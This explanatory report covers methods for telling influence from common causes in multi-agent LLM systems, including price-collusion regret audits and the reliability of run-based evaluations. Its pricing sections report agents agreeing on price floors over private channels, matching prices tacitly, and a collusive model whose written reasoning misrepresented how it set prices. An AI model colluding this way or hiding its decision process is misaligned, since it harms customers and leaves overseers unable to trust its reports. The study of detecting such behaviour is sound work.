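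A majority vote cannot correct mistakes that most members share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between these errors, the joint rate is

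$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated partner is wrong 25% of the time, this joint rate is 9.5% and most of the benefit disappears. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a second model as a checker should therefore treat the model's accuracy as at least as important as who developed it.

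### Comparing groups with isolated copies

All these correlations arose without contact between the models. An experimenter can find out what contact adds by giving the same task to a group and to isolated copies of the same models. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) used this control to study whether agents develop different social roles. Seven different language models planned a food-delivery app or a festival in a group chat. The prompt told each model only its name and the names of the others. Two other models labelled 13,786 messages from 208 runs for behaviours such as assigning tasks, expressing agreement and naming specific technologies.

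In the groups, 64.3% of messages contained at least one of five such behaviours, compared with 4.2% when agents worked alone. El Kandoussi concludes that the agents' profiles emerged from interaction and were not existing defaults of the models. The comparison is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because two of the behaviours could hardly occur when an agent had nobody to name. A message counts as leadership only if it assigns a task to another named agent, and as agreement only if it names the agent it agrees with. Naming at least two technologies, which an agent can do alone, fell from 39% of messages in the groups to 4% in isolation. This is better evidence that the group setting had an effect, but agents in a group also had a growing conversation to respond to.

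A model could also have a default behaviour that appears only when it interacts with other agents. Giving every model the same scripted partner would test for this. If the models still behaved differently from one another, the differences would come from the models rather than from how a particular group developed.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) matched their isolated agents more carefully. Eight copies of one Qwen model each received one of two private briefs about dividing a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds and others did not talk. Before and after, the agents took a ten-question personality test unrelated to the budget. Conversation raised the sum of the changes in five trait scores by 0.917 in one scenario and 0.912 in another.

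In another condition, agents with the same briefs, memory system and number of model calls wrote privately for 30 rounds, without a partner. Private writing raised the total by 0.688 and 0.713, about three quarters as much as conversation did. Conversation raised it by 0.230 and 0.200 more, but these differences were not statistically significant. Their confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so a partner might add nothing or account for around half of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that 30 rounds of activity change an agent's answers, but much weaker evidence that other agents cause the change.

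The title's claim about independence also needs separate evidence, because all the agents can change without becoming dependent on one another. The correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, so any dependence measured by this test was small.

### Controlling messages and links

Experimenters can also control the messages agents receive. Soffer and colleagues wrote the peers' answers in advance because real peers would vary in accuracy and influence one another, which would put different pressure on each model tested. A change from the answer a model gives alone is then good evidence that the messages had an effect. But the test cannot measure how often a real group would produce seven identical wrong answers.

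Randomly choosing which agents in a real group can see one another stops their traits from affecting who is linked, which removes the arrows from traits to links in Shalizi and Thomas's diagram. Suppose 55% of linked pairs agree and 40% of unlinked pairs do. A shared model or price feed affects both kinds of pair alike, so the extra 15 percentage points are evidence of influence. The true effect may be larger, since influence can reach unlinked agents through others. A marketplace operator could run this test without access to the models by randomly varying which listings each agent sees.

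Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, compared many separate populations of agents. Agents chose among 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents saw no information about others' choices, while 16 populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had received. Eight of these 16 also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

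A shared taste should make the same songs popular in every population, while influence can make different songs popular because a few early recommendations attract more. Hashemi and colleagues measured the difference in each song's share of recommendations between two populations, then averaged over all songs and pairs of populations. A song that receives 90% of recommendations in one population and 20% in another, for example, differs by 70 percentage points. For every model, the average was close to zero when agents had no popularity information and higher when they did. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did, also for every model.

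Influence between agents can still produce the same outcome in every population. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, large populations could all settle on the same word even though single agents had no preference. Comparing those populations with one another would show no difference, so an observer should also compare them with isolated agents to see the effect of interaction.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different objection to an earlier naming-game study by some of the same researchers. They suggest that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the populations in the study also developed collective biases and responded to a critical mass of committed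 agents. Recognition could explain why agents try to match their partners, but it cannot by itself explain why copies of a model that favour no word when tested alone settle on a particular one together. To do that, they must respond to one another's choices. Evidence of such influence doesn't rule out that training data also shapes those responses.

### Changing the members or their starting times

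Removing an agent tests whether the others depend on it. El Kandoussi's groups included a retired model whose every turn produced an error notice. In the 21 baseline runs, other agents responded to the failure 13 times. They noted the absence eight times, took over work twice and reassigned tasks three times. But the platform sent the error notice to the whole group, so agents may have been reacting to this shared message rather than to the missing work. Every baseline run also included the failed model, so there is no comparison with a working one. A better test would silence a randomly chosen agent in half of the runs, without sending a notice.

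Removal can also miss real influence. Ogburn points out that when several friends affect one person, each friend's effect depends on what the others do. If two agents give a third the same advice, removing only one of them may not change what the third does.

Anthropic's 30 agents all started at once, so staggering their starts would help explain the branch names. An experimenter could start the agents in random order, a few minutes apart. An agent's choice of name would then depend on its starting position if later agents copied or deliberately avoided names already in the repository, but not if the name came only from a shared habit.

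Mixing models removes only one common cause. El Kandoussi used cosine similarity to compare how agents divided their messages among the five behaviours. The average was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. When the different models had an empty system prompt, their average rose to 0.89, so different models can look as alike as copies, depending on the prompt.

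### Rewiring a network

An observer who has only a finished record can compare its network with randomly rewired versions. Each rewiring step swaps the targets of two links, so that A to B and C to D become A to D and C to B. Repeating this step randomizes which accounts are linked but keeps each account's number of incoming and outgoing links. The time and identity shuffles used with synergy scores also randomize some features of the data while preserving others.

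*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) applied this method to 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links. Moltbook had more clustering than the rewired networks, meaning that two accounts connected to the same third account were more often connected to each other. It also divided more clearly into communities, and its busiest accounts were more likely to interact with quiet ones. The share of accounts in the largest connected part of the network was about the same as in the rewired networks, so the number of links per account is enough to explain it.

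Hou and Ji report fewer closed groups of three accounts than in the rewired networks. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because higher clustering would normally mean more of these groups. They counted the groups in a sample of 5,000 accounts, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

The comparison shows that differences in activity alone do not explain who interacts with whom on Moltbook. It does not show that accounts influence one another, because accounts with similar instructions or interests would also form clusters. Rewiring removes the effects of both similarity and influence, so it cannot tell them apart.

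### When the cause matters

Someone responsible for safety might object that correlated failure is dangerous whatever causes it. Anthropic similarly warns that a system is more prone to sudden collapse if all its agents make the same bet. The job queue that received 2.4 million requests was just as overloaded whether the agents copied one another or shared a habit.

The objection holds for estimating the size of a risk, but an operator who wants to reduce the risk needs to know its cause. An operator who blamed the flood on imitation might stop the agents from communicating. If the real cause was a shared habit, the flood would continue, and the agents could no longer use a possible remedy that Anthropic suggests, a central forum where they could agree on protocols. The operator also needs to know the cause to estimate the risk of adding agents, changing their model or connecting them differently,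 because past failures may then be a poor guide.

| Decision | Does it need the cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much spare capacity to keep | No, if the group stays the same | The load depends on how many agents act at once |
| How far to trust a unanimous vote | No, if the group stays the same | The measured rate of joint errors is enough |
| Whether to restrict messages | Yes | Restrictions prevent only failures that spread through messages |
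| Whether to use several models | Yes | A different model doesn't remove a shared prompt or a faulty data feed |
| Whether to remove one agent | Yes | Removal changes the others' behaviour only if they respond to that agent |
| Whether to accuse sellers of coordinating prices | Yes | A rise in shared costs can produce the same price movements |

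## Testing for price collusion from market records

Prices alone cannot establish collusion, because shared costs can also move prices together. Economists have developed a test for pricing records that has formal guarantees about which sellers will pass and which will fail. Few other behavioural tests for groups of agents offer such guarantees. However, the guarantees concern whether one seller behaves competitively, which is related to collusion but not the same.

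### The profit index

The simplest measure places sellers' profits on a scale from competition to monopoly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, define it as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the profit when each seller sets its best price given the others' prices, and $\pi^M$ is the profit when the sellers set prices as a single monopolist would. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

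Their basic market has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price is about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223, and the monopoly price is about 1.92, which earns 0.337. If both charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.304 - 0.223}{0.337 - 0.223} \approx 0.71.$$

Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning algorithms, which estimate by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation, set prices in this market. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, yet the index ended up between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. Small positive values are weak evidence of collusion in this experiment because the algorithms could choose only from a fixed list of prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list gives an index of about 0.12.

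The index requires the sellers' costs and a model of demand, and an outside observer may have neither. If an observer sees the price of 1.70 but believes that each unit costs 1.20, the index falls from 0.71 to 0.25. At a cost of 1.26, the competitive price would be 1.70 and the index would be zero.

Even an accurate index does not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues say collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable to cut prices. They discuss an earlier study in which algorithms without memory kept prices even higher than algorithms with memory did. The algorithms without memory could not punish anyone, and may have kept prices high because they failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at how their own algorithms responded to a price cut, and found a temporary punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices.

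Testing for punishment can also miss collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can settle permanently on high prices without communicating or punishing one another. A low index is therefore better evidence of competition than a high index is of collusion, if the cost estimates are accurate.

### Agreements and matching prices

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale price was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic then removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

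A search for messages about price floors would catch the agents with the private channel but find nothing on the others. So when agents can see one another's prices, the absence of such messages is very weak evidence that they are competing.

Identical prices are not strong evidence of collusion either. In the textbook version of this game, where all products are the same, competition also drives sellers to a single price, close to their wholesale cost. Copies of one model might also choose the same markup without looking at the board. An observer would want to know how far the matched price was above 10 and whether isolated copies would have chosen it anyway.

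US law mostly depends on whether collusion is communicated or tacit. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court has described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that a court can order firms to stop talking but can hardly order them to ignore how their competitors will react. The algorithmic pricing cases so far fit this approach. In its case against RealPage, for example, the Department of Justice alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data. Anthropic's agents with the listings board did nothing comparable, although customers could be just as badly off.

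Access to the agents' reasoning would not fully solve this problem. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the prices and written reasoning of nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately stated its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decision process also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

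### Regret on a short price history

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) defines a seller as non-collusive if its prices are approximately the best response to the market it faces, including its rivals' prices, regardless of what the seller said or intended. Non-collusive prices can still move together. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they all know demand is higher.

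Regret measures how far a seller's choices are from a best response. It is the extra profit the seller could have made by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the invented price history below, a seller has a cost of \$1 per unit and can charge \$3, \$4 or \$5.

| Round | Market | Price charged | Sales at \$3 | Sales at \$4 | Sales at \$5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | \$3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
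| 2 | Busy | \$5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | Quiet | \$3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Busy | \$5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The seller made \$20 in each quiet round and \$24 in each busy one, an average of \$22. Best-in-hindsight regret compares this average with what the best single price would have earned. Charging \$3 throughout would also have averaged \$22, while \$4 would have averaged \$18 and \$5 would have averaged \$12. The regret is therefore zero.

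Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If $\sigma$ is a rule for replacing prices and $u^t(p)$ is the profit from charging $p$ in round $t$, calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R = \max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u^t(\sigma(p^t)) - u^t(p^t)\bigr].$$

Replacing \$3 would not have helped. But replacing \$5 with \$4 would have raised the profit in each busy round from \$24 to \$30. Averaged over all four rounds, the \$6 gain in each of the two busy rounds gives a calibrated regret of \$3 per round.

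The seller changed its price when the market was busy, so it could tell busy rounds from quiet ones, but it did not use that information to maximise its profit. It might be keeping to \$5 because of an understanding with a rival that does the same. Best-in-hindsight regret misses this because the seller's good choices in quiet rounds offset its poor choices in busy ones.

Hartline and colleagues construct a similar case with two sellers that both charge most buyers 0.66. One seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. This seller earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so its best-in-hindsight regret isn't positive. Its calibrated regret is positive because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

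### From a record to a verdict

A market record normally does not show how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The audit estimates these sales by using the randomness in the seller's algorithm. For each round, the seller's transcript lists the probability of each possible price, the price drawn and the resulting sales. The auditor divides the sales by the probability of the price drawn to get that price's estimate for the round, and enters zero for every other price. Suppose an algorithm charges \$4 with a probability of 10% and sells 10 units whenever it does. The estimate for \$4 is 100 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages out to the correct 10.

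An ordinary interaction record contains the prices and perhaps the sales, but not the probabilities. A marketplace operator would have to require sellers to log the probabilities.

If the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, it calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and takes the lowest result, called the plausible regret. In the example, the regret at a cost of $c$ dollars is $5 - 2c$ for costs between \$1 and \$2.50. The plausible regret is \$1 if the auditor considers costs from \$1 to \$2 plausible, and zero if the range extends to \$2.50.

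The auditor also chooses a regret threshold $r$ and an error rate $\alpha$. With enough data, the audit guarantees that:

- a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$;
- a seller whose plausible regret is at least $2r$ fails with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

There is no guarantee for sellers in between. The audit adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, so a seller with too little data fails.

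For $k$ price levels, a maximum price of $\bar p$ and a probability of at least $\underline\pi$ for every price, the number of rounds that is enough is

$$T = 2\log\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

With five price levels, a maximum price of 1, a threshold of 0.05, an error rate of 5% and a probability of at least 5% for each price, $T$ is about 61 million rounds.

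A seller that randomises more reduces the data requirement but charges bad prices more often. Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt an existing algorithm by occasionally drawing a price at random, which adds at most $k\underline\pi$ to its regret when the maximum price is 1. In this example, that bound is 0.25, five times the threshold. Lowering $\underline\pi$ to 1% reduces the bound to 0.05 but increases the data requirement to 1.4 billion rounds.

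These are worst-case figures, and a real audit might need much less data. Hartline's (2026) review of this research, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, says that the main lesson of the result is how the amount of data required scales with each quantity. For example, halving the regret threshold quadruples the number of rounds needed. The test could suit online markets with very frequent sales, but a shop that changes its prices once a day would never produce enough data.

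### The 2025 refinement

The original audit requires every price to have some chance of being drawn in every round. A competitive seller could fail just because it always chooses \$2.99 over \$3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by testing pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data.

For a price that the seller never uses, the auditor assumes that sales would equal those at the nearest lower price the seller does use. This is an upper bound, since raising a price does not increase demand. If the seller uses no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would buy. The auditor then calculates the calibrated regret as before, takes the lowest value over the plausible costs, adds a margin of error and compares the result with $2r$.

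Suppose the seller in the table occasionally charged \$3 in busy rounds but never \$4. Sales at \$4 could then be as high as 12, for a profit of \$36. If we ignore the occasional rounds at \$3, the pessimistic regret would be \$6 instead of the true \$3. A competitive seller can fail the test this way if it has not tried enough prices to show that its choices are good. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think sellers should have to provide the evidence.

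The refinement also lets the auditor estimate the probabilities from how often each price appears over a period, if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly. Nobody has yet designed a test for whether an algorithm changes slowly enough.

The 2025 paper also shows a weakness of best-in-hindsight regret that an opponent can exploit even when neither seller has private information. Many standard learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most in total so far. If \$6 is ahead of \$5 by \$1,000 but starts to earn \$1 less per round, such an algorithm may take about 1,000 rounds to switch. Hartline and colleagues construct a market where an opponent uses this delay to keep both sellers' prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, yet both would pass an audit based on best-in-hindsight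 regret because their regret approaches zero.

If the two sellers keep prices this high, the calibrated regret of at least one of them cannot approach zero. An opponent might still manipulate a seller whose own calibrated regret is low, but the opponent would then fail the audit.

### Passing with the wrong cost

The audit's most serious weakness is that a collusive price can look like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues showed this by simulating two Q-learning sellers whose true costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, while one who considered 0.3 plausible would not.

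The algorithm found prices that happened to suit a seller with higher costs, although nobody had given it false costs. A seller could also cause this deliberately by giving its algorithm false costs, and the pricing data might look the same.

These figures compare estimates of regret without the margin of error. Each simulation lasted a million rounds, and the least likely prices had a probability of only about 0.05%. At an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a margin of about 150, although no price in the market exceeds 0.95. With this margin included, the complete audit would have failed every seller. Regret calculated from the true demand follows the same pattern as the estimates, so the weakness is still real.

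Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in a particular market, and suggest that companies supplying pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. This information makes the audit more useful but reduces its original appeal, which was that the auditor needed to know little about the seller.

### A group property and a test of one seller

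Collusion involves at least two sellers, but the audit examines one at a time. Hartline defends this choice by arguing that a seller should be able to comply whatever its rivals do. He also describes the audit as a test of competitive behaviour rather than of collusion. A seller that charges too much out of ignorance fails just like one that leads a cartel, so a failure is a reason to investigate, especially when false accusations would do serious harm.

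When every seller's calibrated regret at its true cost approaches zero, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by replacing one of its prices with another. If only some sellers pass the test, this conclusion does not follow, because a seller that has not passed may be manipulating the rest.

A pass also applies only to the run that produced the data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% in groups of two, 36% in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when these agents faced Q-learning agents instead. A seller that passes in one market could therefore fail in another without any change to its software.

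Some harmful patterns do not appear in any single seller's record. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions where each bidder's own bids look exactly like competitive ones, but several bidders tend to bid high or low at the same time. The auctioneer receives the highest bid, so it earns less when bids move together. For example, if two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but only 1/2 when they are always identical.

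Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one bidder's history flags these bidders no more often than honest ones, no matter how much data it uses. Regret audits may also fail, because a threshold lenient enough to pass honest but erratic bidders would pass these bidders too.

Comparing bids can show that they are correlated, but not why. Xu and colleagues found that separate deployments of one language model made somewhat correlated bids, while different models did not. They describe this as a form of collusion, but "common cause" is a better description when copies bid alike without responding to one another. In the real auction market they examined, many bidders were already strongly correlated, partly because one operator can lawfully run several of them. They recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to separate conspiracies from shared operation.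 This count would be more useful for assessing how competitive a market is than for accusing particular bidders of collusion.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) tests sellers jointly. The auditor queries each pricing algorithm for the price it would set after every possible combination of last period's prices, then draws an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow. With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine combinations. In one competitive example, all nine lead directly to the low price. In the collusive examples, seven lead first to the low price, which punishes any deviation, and then back to the high price.

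One of their measures counts how many combinations pass through the same intermediate point. The count is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive ones. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, this measure and two related ones had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit index. None of the three requires information about costs or demand.

The method requires querying the algorithms, which an observer with only a market record cannot do. It also assumes that an algorithm always gives the same answer in the same situation, which language models often do not. And it misses collusion sustained by the threat that a single deviation will end cooperation forever. In the small market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method treats as competitive contain such a threat.

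### Settings without prices

A regret audit needs a payoff for each action, an estimate of what other actions would have earned, and a reason to want agents to pursue their own payoffs. Auctions and other markets can meet all three conditions, but many shared tasks do not meet the last one.

Playing best responses protects customers from a cartel, but it can ruin a group whose members need to cooperate. In a fishery, for example, an agent that takes as many fish as it can this month has no regret for that month, but it would have regret if it left fish for the others. Anthropic's agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They all defected at once, which sharply reduced their overall rewards. A regret test that considers each round separately would still give them a perfect score.

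Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, adapt regret to cooperative work by measuring the loss to the group's shared goal. Their agents divide up tasks such as software tickets or hospital transfers. If $F$ is the value of an assignment to the whole group, $x^*$ is the best assignment and $x_S$ contains the choices of a coalition $S$, the coalition is collusive at level $\Delta$ (here a chosen threshold, not the profit index) when

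$$F(x^*) - F(x_S, \bar x_{-S}) \geq \Delta.$$

The other agents' choices, $\bar x_{-S}$, stay fixed at a baseline. If the best assignment is worth 100 and the coalition's choices reduce this to 88, the loss is 12, which counts as collusion when $\Delta$ is 10.

Two agents that are bad at planning could cause the same loss. Nakamura and colleagues partly address this with a version of the test in which the loss can be measured against a normal run of the same system instead of the theoretical best. Comparing runs with and without a private channel is more informative, because the agents' ability stays the same.

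One study tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel, and reports that most showed some tendency to collude without being instructed to. Using a private channel does not prove a harmful purpose, however. In one message given as an example of unprompted behaviour, an agent proposes dividing the tasks to avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork.

They also had a language model judge the agents' messages, and found cases of "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions. The opposite happened on Anthropic's listings board, where there were coordinated prices but no messages. An observer with records of both messages and actions should score them separately, because an average could hide either case.

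## Reliability across runs, judges and settings

A difference between runs with and without a private channel is informative only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same system. Repeated runs can differ greatly. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four language-model agents acted as the retailer, distributor, factory and supplier in a supply chain. The metric was the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

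Amar ran three games in which a fire stopped the supplier's production, then repeated them with the same model (GPT-6 Luna), prompts and customer demand. In one game, the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. In the first set of games, the fire seemed to make little difference to the factory's average ratio, which was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it. In the second set, the fire seemed to multiply that ratio by almost six, from 17.1 to 99.4.

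Part of this discrepancy may come from a logging fault. In the first set, some calls to the model failed in the games without a fire, and Amar's software recorded each failure as an order of zero. But no calls failed in the games with a fire, so the differences there came from randomness in the model's choices. Small differences in early orders grew as they moved up the chain.

### Why the run is the independent unit

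Agents in a run share a history, so their messages are not independent observations. Suppose an observer measures the share of messages that defer to another agent. If one agent takes charge early, that share may stay high for the whole run. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the messages within a run are:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For runs of $m$ messages each, it is

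$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 10 runs of 200 messages and $\rho = 0.1$, $D$ is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$. The 2,000 messages therefore carry as much information as $2{,}000/20.9 \approx 96$ independent ones. If 20% of the messages are deferential, treating them all as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 22%. The correct interval is about 12 to 28%.

Longer runs would hardly help, because the effective number of messages cannot exceed 100, the number of runs divided by $\rho$. Ten more runs of the same length would double the effective number to about 191.

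The same correction applies to agents. Zheng and colleagues found that treating the eight agents in a run as independent could understate the variance by a factor of up to 1.91. At that maximum, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. A metric of the whole group, such as collective bias, doesn't need this correction because it is already measured per run.

The correlation between repeated attempts at the same question is easy to overlook. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the intraclass correlation for tests of single agents, but their formula for the standard error of accuracy treats these attempts as independent. GPT-4o was tested on 26 of the hardest questions in the GAIA benchmark, with 64 attempts at each, and was right 6.6% of the time. The formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.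 The reported intraclass correlation of 0.304 implies a design effect of about 20, which raises the standard error to 2.7 points. The smaller figure would be adequate for a claim about only those 26 questions, but Mustahsan and colleagues treat them as a sample from a wider population.

A record's effective sample size can also depend on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An observer studying rare, extreme messages should therefore calculate $\rho$ for those messages rather than for the average.

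*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the design effect is an approximation. A simpler approach is to calculate the metric once per run and analyse those ten numbers. Another is to resample whole clusters when calculating a confidence interval. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the legal cases, papers and inquiries its agents worked on.

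Three runs per condition are too few for most comparisons. As Zheng and colleagues point out, there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two sets of three, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a $p$-value below 0.10. With four runs per condition, there are 70 ways, and the minimum $p$-value is about 0.03.

Rerunning a system with a change that cannot affect the result shows how large a difference chance can produce. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) removed agents that act only after another agent has ranked possible diagnoses, so removing them could not affect the ranking. The ranking's accuracy still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each rerun sampled the diagnoses again. Someone who compared two single runs could have concluded that one of the removed agents was harming the diagnosis.

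### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory divides the variance of a score into parts with different causes. The analyst first decides what to compare, then lists the other conditions that could affect the scores, called facets. Suppose a company wants to compare several ways of organising a group of agents by their rate of deferential messages, and the true rates of these set-ups have a variance of 60 squared percentage points. The company tests each set-up three times on every combination of four tasks and two prompts, and one judge scores all 24 runs.

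| Source | How to estimate it | Variance | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Give the group other tasks | 12 | 12/4 = 3 |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | 6 | 6/2 = 3 |
| Run | Repeat the same task and prompt | 36 | 36/24 = 1.5 |
| Judge | Have another judge score the same records | 4 | 4/1 = 4 |
| Remaining error | Whatever the other sources do not explain | 8 | 8/24 ≈ 0.3 |
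| Model version | Repeat the test after an update | Report separately | – |
| Group size | Repeat the test with more or fewer agents | Report separately | – |

The dependability coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between set-ups:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{set-up}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{set-up}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

A single run of each set-up gives $60/(60+66)$, or 0.48. The 24 runs give $60/(60+11.8)$, or 0.84. The judge was the smallest source of variance at first but is now the largest, because the company averaged over everything else. (The example leaves out interactions, such as a prompt that matters only on some tasks.)

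The company should report a separate score for each model version and group size it plans to use. As the naming game showed, adding agents can reverse what a group settles on, so an average over sizes might not describe any actual group. A score from one version can also become inaccurate when the developer updates the model.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to language models that rate short texts, using simulated data. When one model rated the same texts five times with one prompt, the ratings agreed almost perfectly, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But a single rating had a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74 once Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error. (This coefficient resembles $\Phi$ but ignores errors that shift every score equally, which do not affect rankings.) Five repeated ratings raised it to 0.78,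 while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These figures only illustrate the method, but in general, repetition averages out a judge's random errors without reducing the effect of its consistent preferences.

A study cannot measure the effect of a facet, such as the judge or the prompt, without varying it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability figures from one judge and one prompt mostly reflect the set of responses, and that a judge that makes no errors could get the same low value.

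### More runs or more judges?

If every judge scores every run, the variance of a set-up's average score over $R$ runs and $J$ judges is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{RJ}.$$

Suppose the variances are 36, 4 and 8, as in the invented example, a run costs \$40, and having one judge score it costs \$2.

| Plan | Cost | Variance | Standard error (points) |
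|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 1 judge | \$210 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 runs, 3 judges each | \$230 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 runs, 1 judge | \$420 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 9 runs, 3 judges each | \$414 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 runs, 1 of 3 judges each, in rotation | \$420 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

With five runs and one judge, the company can gain nearly as much precision from two more judges, at \$20, as from five more runs, at \$210. With one judge, the variance cannot fall below 4, however many runs the company buys. After adding judges, it should buy more runs, because variation between runs is then the main source of error.

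The answer changes if the company only wants to know which of two set-ups has the higher rate. A judge that scores everything 3 points too high adds 3 points to both, so the difference between them stays the same. Nine runs with three judges and ten runs with one judge then give almost equally precise comparisons. But this holds only if the judge's error is the same for both set-ups, which is doubtful if the set-ups use different models.

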